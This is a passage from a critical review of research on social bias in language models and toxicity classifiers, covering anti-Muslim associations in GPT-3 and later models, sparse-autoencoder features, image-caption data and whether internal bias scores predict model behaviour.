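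Cheremetiev and colleagues report that, on real tweets, the classifier tended to label harmless posts about immigration or Jewish people as hate. They don't give error rates by topic, and they suspect that some apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. One tweet that annotators labelled harmless blamed an unnamed group for a "white-guilt concept" that was supposedly ravaging western societies.

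### Pretraining or labelled comments

Röttger and colleagues' two BERT classifiers show that labelled data affect which groups a detector is least accurate about. Both started from the same encoder, but on sentences that differed only in the group named, the one fine-tuned on 25,000 tweets was right 71% of the time about disabled people and 35% about women, while the other was right 37% and 52% of the time. Their similar error rates on counter-speech are harder to explain, and could come from the shared encoder or from a gap common to both collections of tweets. According to Gligorić and colleagues, earlier work found that existing collections contain harmless mentions of hateful language wrongly labelled as harmful.

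UNMASK keeps only patterns associated with a label in the fine-tuning data, so every dependence it reports could have come from that data. It would miss a dependence that came from pretraining alone, like the reaction to "gay" that remained after Steed and colleagues removed identity terms from the training comments.

Ravuru and Srivastava found signs that the encoder influences which patterns a classifier picks up. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, although both had learned from the same labels. On CivilComments, both relied on all ten. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst combination of group and label was 56%, compared with 59% for BERT. They suggest that stronger pretraining may make a model absorb links between groups and toxicity more deeply. This remains a guess, because they compared only two encoders,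 which differ in many ways.

They also froze the fine-tuned encoders and retrained only the classification layer, using comments chosen so that each pattern was equally common in toxic and harmless text. The worst accuracy rose to 72% for both models, so the encoders' vectors must already have contained much of the information needed for better decisions. Because the encoders had already been fine-tuned, the experiment can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. For BERT, at least, the improvement isn't evidence of fewer false positives, because its worst results had been on toxic comments that mention Christians.

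Röttger and colleagues suggest a test called inoculation, in which researchers add some of the difficult sentences, correctly labelled, to the fine-tuning data. If a few examples of counter-speech fix the problem, the encoder could represent the distinction and the gap was in the original fine-tuning data. If the errors persist, the model itself may be the cause. But inoculation would not reveal where the original association came from, because new labels could override something learned in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

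A better test would vary both pretraining and fine-tuning, as Steed and colleagues did for identity terms. Researchers could compare an ordinary encoder with one pretrained on text in which words about discrimination appear less often beside insults. They would fine-tune each on the original comments and on a version in which comments about discrimination are no more likely to be toxic than other comments. After several runs of each combination, they would compare false positive rates on harmless comments about racism and sexism. If balancing the labels removed the excess errors, the labels would be the main source. If the errors disappeared only when the encoder changed too, pretraining would be contributing. Removing only the word "racism" from the same harmless comments would show whether the classifier was reacting to that word or to the words around it.

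## Islam, violent crime and extremism in language models

In 2021, researchers found that the language model GPT-3 completed most sentences beginning "Two Muslims walk into a" with a scene of violence. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice, cites four papers from 2020 to 2025 reporting that language models link Islam with violence and terrorism. There is good evidence of this link in GPT-3 and its first successors, but much less for later models. None of the studies below tested whether a stronger link in a pretrained model leads a classifier built on it to flag more harmless comments about Muslims. Most of them examined decoders, which write text by predicting each word from the words before it, rather than encoders like BERT.

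### An analogy run backwards

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, looked for racial and religious stereotypes in word vectors. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States and used the vectors to complete analogies. For "a is to b as c is to ___", the standard method picks the word d with the highest value of

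cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

so the answer should be close to b and c but far from a.

The analogy in the title was a mistake. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) report in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that they confirmed with the team that the first version of the study had reversed the query. The vectors had completed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ___" with "police", the opposite of the stereotype. Later versions replaced the example but kept the title.

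Some of the replacements are weak too. The final version matches "Christian" and "familial" with "Muslim" and "warzone", but when Nissim and colleagues repeated the search, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average. An example from the second version did better, with "terrorist" getting an average rank of 1.6 for "jew is to journalist as muslim is to ___". "Criminal" came second for "caucasian is to lawful as black is to ___", behind "lawful" itself, but "criminal" and "lawful" probably have similar vectors regardless of the groups in the analogy.

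Manzini and colleagues also removed the directions for race and religion from the vectors. They tested the result on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, so we don't know whether the change would have made a toxicity classifier fairer.

### GPT-3 and "Two Muslims walk into a"

Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou gave OpenAI's decoder model GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walk into a" 100 times and searched the completions for words about violence. According to Stanford HAI's *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021), 66% of the completions were violent. The rate was about 20% for Christians and Sikhs, and below 10% for Jews, Buddhists and atheists. GPT-3 invented weapons and settings, so it wasn't simply repeating news reports.

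With 100 completions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. However, the opening is unusual because it sounds like the start of a joke. GPT-3 also completed the analogy "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to ___" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. In the same test, it matched "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time.

Putting a positive sentence such as "Muslims are hardworking" before the opening reduced the violence. With the six adjectives that worked best, the rate fell to 20%, but this probably overstates the method's effect because the researchers picked those adjectives for their low rates. Sources differ on whether 20% matched the original rate for Christians. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) puts that rate at 15%, not 20%.

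In the Canadian study of sentiment, the RoBERTa classifier's threat label also responded mainly to Muslims. But that classifier was a different model with its own fine-tuning data, so the similarity doesn't show that one problem caused the other.

Keywords are a crude way to detect this bias, because a story about a gunman attacking two Muslims at prayer can contain the same keywords as a story about two Muslims attacking someone else. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) therefore separated out completions in which the person named in the prompt did not commit the violence.

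### Names instead of labels

Hemmatian and colleagues used a similar rule to test GPT-3's successors. Annotators read the completions that contained violent keywords and judged whether the people in the prompt had committed a crime. A completion counted as violent if at least one annotator judged that they had. The annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The first model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained on human ratings to make it less harmful. In 1,200 completions of prompts containing words such as "Muslim", the researchers found little violence and only a weak bias against Muslims. They then replaced the religious labels with invented full names common in each religion. In the resulting 960 completions, violence was several times as frequent, and the bias against Muslims was clear.

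The researchers suggest that the retraining weakened the model's association of violence with the word "Muslim" but not with Muslim names. That seems plausible, although such names also suggest a nationality or ethnic group, so the effect may not be purely religious. Names also raised the rate of violence overall, perhaps because a story about a particular person needs a plot.

The abstract reports that ChatGPT was many times more biased than InstructGPT with either kind of prompt. The results section supports this only for religious labels, since the two models produced violence at similar rates with names. Even with labels, ChatGPT produced violence less often than GPT-3 had, partly because the new rule was stricter.

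An auditor who checked only the word "Muslim" would have found little wrong with InstructGPT. Most tests of toxicity classifiers also rely on identity terms, so they could miss false positives on comments that mention someone named Mohammed.

### Features shared by Islam and violence

Relatively few papers study religion in language models in depth, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026). One of them, *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (Simbeck and Mahran, 2025), compares the models' internal features that respond to five religions with those that respond to violence.

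They found the features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors, h, as a longer list of features, f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

loss = (distance between h and the rebuilt vector)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term keeps the features accurate and the second keeps most of them at zero. The list for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable idea, but this isn't guaranteed.

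Simbeck and Mahran took ready-made autoencoders from Neuronpedia, a public website, for five decoders: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Google's Gemma 2. They wrote short sentences such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", using 12 or 13 terms for each religion, and another set with 12 terms such as "terrorist", "extremist" and "bomb". For each sentence, they recorded the 20 most active features. They then counted how many features appeared both for a religion and for violence, and converted the count into an index:

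index = 100 × features the religion shares with violence ÷ average for the five religions

For example, the average in Gemma 2 2B is 38.4. Islam shares 45 features with violence, so its index is 117.

| Model | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism | Index for Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37 | 45 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 117 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 122 |
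| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 24 | 110 |
| GPT-2 small | 35 | 42 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 109 |

Islam comes first in all five models, which would happen about once in 3,125 times if every religion were equally likely to come first in each. But the models aren't fully independent, because three belong to the same family and a single unusual term in the list for Islam could raise its count in all five. In two of the models, Islam leads by only one feature, and Simbeck and Mahran did not test the differences for statistical significance.

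The index is also hard to interpret. In Gemma 2 9B, the other four religions share exactly 17 features with violence. Many of these probably respond to the words "This is", which begin every sentence. If so, the five extra features for Islam are the main finding, and the index understates them by dividing by features that have nothing to do with religion. The paper doesn't identify these five features, which might represent violence or news from the Middle East.

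The paper reports that all the religious sentences together activate 18 different features in Gemma 2 9B, but also that Islam alone shares 22 features with violence. At least one of these counts must be wrong or mislabelled.

### Crime words in the texts behind the features

For a second measure, Simbeck and Mahran searched the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which Neuronpedia also supplies, for 12 words, including "terrorism", "attack", "radical" and "shooting". The table shows the percentage of texts containing at least one of these words.

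| Model | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.77 | 2.98 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 2.44 | 3.46 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| GPT-2 small | 6.43 | 6.88 | 6.74 | 6.72 | 7.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 3.23 | 2.54 | 3.26 | 4.44 |

According to the abstract, Islam is more often linked to features associated with violent language. By this measure, that is true only in the Gemma models. Hinduism has the highest share in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, and Islam is third in Llama, just behind Buddhism.

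Most of the leads are also small. Even if every text were independent, only Islam's lead in the instruction-tuned Gemma and Hinduism's lead in Llama would be too large to explain by chance. The texts are not fully independent, because sentences about different religions often activate the same features and so bring up the same texts.

The two measures conflict most clearly in Llama, where Hinduism shares the fewest features with violence but has the highest proportion of crime words. They can't both be good measures of how strongly the model associates Hinduism with violence.

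A keyword count can show that the texts that activate a feature often contain words associated with crime, but not whether those texts are about crime or who committed it. "Attack" appears in reports of heart attacks and chess games, "shooting" in advice on photography and "radical" in chemistry. A report of an arson attack on a mosque would count towards Islam's share even though Muslims were the victims.

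The count may also reflect the collection of texts more than the model. Simbeck and Mahran list a different collection for each model family: OpenWebText for GPT-2, the Pile for Gemma and SlimPajama for Llama. GPT-2's shares are about two to four times Gemma's, even for Buddhism, perhaps only because OpenWebText contains more news. Simbeck and Mahran suggest that Hinduism's high shares come from coverage of political conflict, but they didn't test this.

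They also did not check whether the features influence what the models write. Switching off the extra features for Islam and repeating the "Two Muslims" test would be a direct way to find out. A feature that responds to Islam may also fail to isolate religion, just as sparse autoencoders failed to isolate race in a study of mortgage decisions.

### MIRAGE, a test without results

A behavioural test of newer models exists only as a design so far. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test of six decoders: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. The abstract presents findings about all six, but the numbers are placeholders, according to the limitations section. The draft also names Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of Mistral Large in some places, and the rates for the same model on the same task differ between two tables. The paper therefore provides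 no evidence on whether the bias is worse in plain completion, in step-by-step reasoning or in decisions by AI agents.

The design improves on the GPT-3 experiment. It uses 1,200 prompts, each in five versions that describe a person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The model continues the text in one condition and reasons step by step first in another. In the third, it acts as an agent and handles a case file about a loan, a job application, a refugee claim or a reported social media post. The researchers add news articles to some prompts to see whether recent coverage of conflict makes the answers more violent.

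The task about social media posts comes close to measuring a filter's false positives. The post is about a remark at a public meeting that made people uncomfortable but contained no specific threat. Twelve users have reported the post, and the model must recommend removing it, keeping it or sending it to a human reviewer. Recommending removal more often when the post mentioned a Muslim would be the kind of error a biased toxicity classifier makes.

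The rules for labelling violence are stricter than a keyword search. A completion counts if it shows or implies that the person committed violence, or if it describes the group as terrorists or extremists in its own words. Neutral news about an attack by someone else doesn't count. One rule is looser, because it includes violence in which the person is a "central actor", which could describe a victim. A classifier based on GPT-4 applies the rules, and people check 10% of its labels.

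The measure for the agent tasks needs fixing before anyone uses it. It is

asymmetry = 100 × average of |score for the Muslim version − score for the other version|

where scores run from 0 to 1. Because the formula ignores the sign, random variation looks like bias. Suppose a model gives the Muslim version 0.6 and the Christian version 0.4 in half the cases, and the reverse in the other half. It treats the two groups equally on average, but its asymmetry is 20 points. Mohammad and Sheikh plan to report a version with the sign as well, which would avoid the problem.

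They also plan to look inside the three models whose weights are public, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The method, called the logit lens, converts the internal vector at each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if that layer were the last. At every layer, the researchers would compare how likely the model is to continue with a word such as "bomb" or "attack" in the Muslim version and in the matched version:

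difference = log( probability of violent words, Muslim version ÷ probability of violent words, other version )

If the value were above zero in the middle layers but disappeared in the last few, that would suggest that training had hidden the association without removing it. This test would measure the association between Muslims and violence in both the internal representations and the output of the same models, which none of the other studies here did. Abid and his colleagues tested only what GPT-3 wrote, and Simbeck and Mahran examined only internal features.

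### Criminals in six models

*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) measured both the internals and the outputs of the same models, but for criminals instead of Muslims. It covered six decoders from the Qwen and Llama families. Two were small and four were medium-sized, including two that had learned to reason from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

The team measured the internal association by computing a direction from lists of positive and negative words, as in the concept-direction methods used on classifiers, and locating various kinds of people along it. "Criminal" was the most negative in all six models. They measured behaviour by giving each model 50 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, such as two criminals or two women.

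| Model | Probability of choosing the criminals |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 4B | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 95.7% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 58.6% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that small models are biased against criminals, that larger ones are not, and that training on another model's reasoning brings the bias back. Their conclusion assumes that choosing the criminals means letting them die. But in the appendix's sample prompt, the model has to choose which group the car should *save*. If all 50 prompts were worded that way, Qwen 2.5 4B saved the criminals every time, and the two models they consider unbiased usually let the criminals die. At one point, they also define bias as consistently choosing the other group over the criminals.

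The order of the options may matter too. The criminals are "Choice 0" in the sample prompt, and the team's formula for the last two models always counts "0" as the criminal answer. A model that tends to answer "0" would therefore appear to prefer criminals. Repeating the test with the options reversed would show whether it does.

Whichever reading is right, the internal association does not explain the models' behaviour. "Criminal" ranks as the most negative term in every model, yet the models' choices range from almost never to always. "Criminal" is negative by definition, so its ranking is unsurprising and is a much poorer test of prejudice than the ranking of a word like "Muslim", which should be neutral.

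The team also tried to find which parts of each model drive the choice. They switched off individual attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and recorded the change in the probability of choosing the criminals. For the most influential head in each model, the change was between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. All six changes are reported as positive, which by the paper's definition means that removing the head made the model more likely to choose the criminals. Removing a head that drives that choice should make it less likely, so either the signs are reversed or these heads were reducing the probability of that choice. In either case, effects this small don't explain differences of up to 99 points between models.

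### From web captions to image models

The studies so far did not trace the associations back to pretraining data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, came closer with images. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions, and developers have used it to train versions of CLIP. The team used software to find about 200 million people in the pictures and to label each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. They then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime words and calculated

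change = group's share of the images with crime words ÷ group's share of all images − 1

People who looked Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often than expected in images with crime words, so a group that made up 2% of the collection would make up about 6% of those images. Black people appeared 51% more often than expected and men 57% more often, while white and East Asian people both appeared 22% less often. Captions about people who looked Middle Eastern were also the most negative. Excluding neutral captions, VADER, the word-list sentiment tool, rated 40% of them negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

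These figures describe appearance, not religion, although the two overlap in this collection. The topics the team found typical of Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. The crime figure may also be inflated. The team chose training pictures for the labelling software partly by searching captions for words such as country names. If many pictures from the Middle East show war, the software might have learned to treat soldiers or ruined streets as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern. Human annotators also found these labels difficult, agreeing with each other only slightly more than with the software (kappas of 0.65 and 0.64).

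Girrbach and colleagues used gender to measure how much of the bias reaches trained models. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching pictures with how strongly CLIP associated the word with women. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures they used to test CLIP. It was 0.80 for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on a related collection.

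The team summarises this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias from the data. The percentage is the square of the correlation (0.84² is about 0.71), so it measures how well the data predict *which* words a model associates with women. It does not measure how much of the bias in the data reaches the model, and would stay the same if CLIP doubled every imbalance in its training data. The lowest correlation, 0.75, gives only 57%.

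The estimate doesn't cover the crime words or the negative captions about Middle Eastern people. The team tried the same comparison for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white. They also didn't train a new CLIP model on altered data, which would have shown whether changing the captions changes the associations.

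Of the models in these studies, CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, is the closest to the encoders that developers use for toxicity filters. The high correlations for gender suggest that an encoder's associations closely follow its training data, but they don't show that a classifier's errors follow the encoder's associations. Ramos and colleagues looked for a similar link between bias in CLIP models and bias in the systems built on them, and found no significant correlation.

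## Prompted models and bias scores computed from concept directions

Instead of fine-tuning a classifier, developers can prompt a generative model to classify a comment as toxic or not. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps everything it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can overwrite some of that, and RoBERTa learned much of its bias from the labelled comments even without pretraining. A prompted classifier has no labelled comments to learn bias from, except any examples in the prompt.

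If this reasoning is right, bias in the model should predict bias on a prompted task better than on a fine-tuned one. The main evidence comes from researchers at Apple, who reported a link for gender in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) and extended it to other groups in *Bias after Prompting* (September 2025).

### One model, two ways of asking

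The 2025 study tested four generative models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Its main task was WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences that each contain a pronoun and two of 40 occupations. For each occupation the researchers calculated

selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it does so when the pronoun is female

A model that picks "nurse" in 20% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 70% of those with a female one scores −50 points. The team measured this score first by having the model continue plain text, then by asking it multiple-choice questions, either with no examples (zero-shot) or after three worked examples (few-shot). The table gives the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, and the correlation across occupations between the plain-text and prompted scores.

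| Model | Plain text | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Correlation, zero-shot / few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

(Mistral's zero-shot results are identical to those of Llama 3 8B to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.)

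These correlations are far higher than those for fine-tuned encoders, but they compare two kinds of behaviour. The plain-text score depends on which occupation the model assigns a higher probability as the continuation, not on the model's internal vectors. The result shows that a model's preferences persist when the question is asked differently, but not that a researcher could find those preferences inside the model and use them to predict its answers.

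The Apple team used the same measure on both sides because earlier studies had often compared unlike measures. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves two possible explanations for the high correlations. Prompting may preserve bias better than fine-tuning does, or matched measures on identical sentences may agree better than unmatched ones. Fine-tuning Llama on the same task and scoring it the same way would distinguish between these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

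A high correlation is also easy to get on WinoBias, because half its occupations are stereotypically male and half female. If a model scored around +50 on one half and −50 on the other, and the scores within each half varied at random by about 15 points in each measurement, the correlation between two measurements would still be about 0.92. But the first measurement would not help predict which of the male occupations scored worst in the second.

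The correlation also stayed at 0.94 for Llama 3 70B, although that model lost more than half its bias in the zero-shot test. The scores are a poor guide for choosing a model, because Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four on plain text but the second least biased in the few-shot test.

### Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt

All four models had already been through instruction tuning, a general form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers therefore repeated the test on versions of Mistral and Falcon without it, and the correlations were just as high (0.96 to 0.98). Each model's plain-text scores with and without instruction tuning also correlated closely with each other, at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

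So fine-tuning does not always overwrite a model's pattern of bias. This may be because general instructions contain little evidence about the question being tested, as with the cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied.

Examples in a prompt could provide such evidence without changing any weights. The team gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 examples, some of which contradicted gender stereotypes. The correlation with the plain-text scores never fell below 0.90, but the average bias fell to 15.1 points with 100 anti-stereotypical examples concentrated on the most biased occupations. When the model reasoned step by step, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers describe this kind of prompt as fairer than the others, but they report an average bias of 34.4 points for it, well above the zero-shot result.

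### Religion, age and other groups

For other groups, the study used BBQ-lite, a set of questions about short scenes, such as which of two party guests was rude. It measures what share of the model's answers naming a type of person are answers to unfavourable questions. The study ran this test only on Llama 3 8B. The zero-shot correlations were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

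The highest correlations are the least informative. Age has only two categories, old and not old, and the plain-text measurement has no random variation, so it gives only two distinct values. Repeating the prompted test with five random seeds adds points to the chart but no new categories. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows little more than that the same category scored higher on both measurements. The researchers also report only the topics with statistically significant correlations. Disability and race, which the BBQ questions also cover, are missing.

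### Prompts that ask for fairness

A better prompt may not remove pretrained bias. Instructions to avoid stereotypes barely helped Llama 3 8B, lowering its average bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Asking it to explain the stereotypes before answering raised the figure to 29.0.

Two other methods had larger effects. One replaces the occupations with neutral placeholders, gets an answer, and then repeats the question with the original words. The other starts the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men. In the table, the number before the slash is the average bias, and the number after it is the correlation with the plain-text scores.

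| Model | No mitigation | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 / 0.98 | 5.7 / 0.69 | 18.1 / −0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 / 0.94 | 6.0 / 0.88 | 29.0 / −0.80 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 / 0.97 | 18.0 / 0.93 | 15.5 / 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 / 0.98 | 16.4 / 0.95 | 15.9 / −0.56 |

The researchers judge each method mainly by whether it lowers the correlation, and conclude that none works consistently. But placeholders reduced the size of the bias in all four models. Reversed stereotypes made the correlation for Llama 3 70B strongly negative but nearly tripled its bias, because the model was now biased towards the opposite stereotypes.

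The team also replaced the outputs of Mistral's ten most biased attention heads, out of 1,024, with their average values. The bias on plain text fell from 34.1 to 27.0 points. They didn't prompt the altered model, so they didn't test whether reducing the bias on plain text also reduces it when the model is prompted.

### When the second task is a decision

The link may disappear when the two tasks differ more. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. Each model first divided 100 points among possible social backgrounds for a surname. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common ones. The models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid,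 with only the names changed.

The strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect on the scores (r = 0.20, p = 0.63). Gemini had the strongest association, but elite names changed its scores by only 0.01 points. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations and was the only model with a nominally significant preference for elite names (0.15 points).

With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. There was also little bias to predict, since five of the models treated the two kinds of name the same to within a tenth of a standard deviation. The applications listed relevant evidence, which reduced the influence a stereotype could have. On WinoBias, the zero-shot bias of Llama 3 8B was also lower when the text gave more evidence, at 7.3 points on sentences with a grammatical clue compared with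 48.7 on ambiguous ones. A prompted toxicity filter might likewise be more biased on a short comment than on a long one, but neither study tested toxicity.

### How BiasLens computes a score

In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that a model's internal vectors alone can be used to predict how it will behave. Their method, BiasLens, is meant to avoid writing test questions for every group and topic. Its score compares a target concept, such as food, with two reference concepts, such as positive and negative sentiment.

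For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences, and the researchers add 150 random sentences from the web. At every layer of the model, they find the concept's direction by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets, as in TCAV. They then use steering to produce an internal vector that represents the concept. They run a single neutral prompt, such as "From the moment I arrived", through the model and add the direction repeatedly at each layer until the classifier gives a 99.9% probability that the concept is present.

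A sparse autoencoder converts the model's final vector into a list of features, once with steering and once without. Gao and colleagues scale both lists to a standard length and subtract the unsteered list from the steered one. The result, C, represents the concept, and the bias score is

score = | cos(C for the target, C for reference 1) − cos(C for the target, C for reference 2) |

Suppose the autoencoder has only four features: reviews in general, food, praise and complaints. Without steering, the prompt activates only the first, so the feature activations are (1, 0, 0, 0).

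| Concept | Features after steering | C |
|---|---|---|
| Food | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−1, 0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Positive | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Negative | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |

The cosine is 0.8 between food and positive and 0.5 between food and negative, so the bias score is 0.3. Food and complaints share no active feature, yet their cosine is 0.5 because the subtraction removed the same starting feature from both. Some of the similarity between any two concepts therefore comes from the prompt.

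The formula takes an absolute value, which discards the sign, so a group that the model links to praise could get the same score as one it links to complaints. Someone trying to predict which groups a toxicity filter will wrongly flag would need to keep the sign.

### Six topics in three models

Gao and colleagues report correlations above 0.85 between bias scores computed from concept directions and behavioural measures. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to classify reviews as positive or negative. The target concepts were six topics rather than social groups: acting, comedy and music in film reviews, and food, price and service in Yelp business reviews. Each figure below is a rank correlation across those six topics.

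| Behavioural measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F1 score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Change in output when the sentiment of a template changes | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Difference between each group's outputs and the overall pattern | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Only four of the twelve correlations exceed 0.85. With six topics, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant, and one of the significant correlations is negative, at −0.94. Correlations for the gap in true positive rate, the measure most like a gap in false positives, range from strongly positive to strongly negative. The gap in F1 agrees best, but the paper defines it both as a gap between reviews that mention the topic and those that don't, and as a gap between positive and negative reviews.

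The individual scores in the appendix suggest that many of these figures arise because the measures separate the film topics from the Yelp topics. In Gemma 2 9B, BiasLens and all four behavioural measures rank every film topic above every Yelp topic. In Llama, BiasLens ranks every Yelp topic above every film topic. Two of the behavioural measures agree with it, and the other two rank the film topics higher. If the order within each collection is random, two measures that separate the collections will have an average rank correlation of 0.77 when they put the same collection first and −0.77 when they put different ones first. The researchers also used different steering prompts for films and Yelp reviews, so the prompts may account for some of the difference between the collections. Separation of the collections does not explain the 0.94 for Gemma 2 2B, where the ranking mixes topics from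 both.

They also compared BiasLens with SEAT, the sentence version of the word-association test, on how strongly the models associate occupations with gender. The correlation was 0.79 in Gemma 2 2B, but it covered only the 15 occupations with a significant result on a one-sided SEAT test, all of which lean male. The test excluded "receptionist" and "housekeeper", the two most strongly gendered occupations. In the full list of 40, the five occupations with the strongest gender associations on SEAT have an average BiasLens score of 0.23, slightly below the overall average of 0.26.

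For Llama, 26 of the 40 occupations have a BiasLens score of exactly zero, and the rest score 0.0039 or 0.0078. These are 1/256 and 2/256, so they probably reflect rounding in low-precision arithmetic.

Gao and colleagues didn't check any of the study's medical findings against model behaviour. They write that a patient's insurance status can lead a model to biased diagnoses, based on a score of 0.11 in Gemma 2 2B for the association between surgery and public versus private insurance, but they didn't ask the model to diagnose anyone. The score is also unsigned, so it doesn't show which patients the model associates with surgery.

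The autoencoder may not help either. The evidence that it brings out the right features is a few worked cases, such as one where food-related features ranked higher after processing. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* compared measurements with and without a sparse autoencoder in a system that scores spoken English. That autoencoder made concepts easier to separate but weakened the bias signal, most in the small layers where the signal had been clearest.

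### Towards a fair test

A fair test of BiasLens as a predictor of classifier bias would use a signed score and dozens of identity terms, as Steed and colleagues did. Researchers would fix the prompts and example sentences before looking at the models' behaviour. They would then compare the scores with false positive rates on harmless comments in several models, and check whether BiasLens predicts those rates better than a simpler measure, such as the words a model uses to complete a sentence about each group.

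The closest existing study uses a different internal score. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measured how fine-tuning moves a group towards positive or negative sentences inside a model. Fine-tuning rearranges the whole internal space, so they described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed sentences, which makes the two versions of the model comparable. Their measure is

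shift = (closeness to positive − closeness to negative) after fine-tuning − the same difference before it

A negative shift means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. The team fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmful and on harmless data, then blended the two resulting models in five proportions, which gave seven versions of each model from safe to harmful. They compared the shifts with changes in three tests of biased or toxic output. The correlation was significant in the expected direction in 15 of 18 settings. With full fine-tuning, it ranged from −0.62 to −0.84 for Llama, but only from −0.31 to −0.37 for Gemma.

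This is much better evidence than the six topics provide, because it covers social groups, keeps the sign and has more data. It also compares internal vectors with what the models write. But the correlations pool all the versions and groups. If harmful training made a model worse about every group, the shift and the output would correlate even if the shift didn't indicate which groups the model treated worst. One control result is consistent with that explanation. On one test, a measure of how far the vectors had moved, regardless of sentiment, ranked a more biased Llama result above a less biased one 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the full method.

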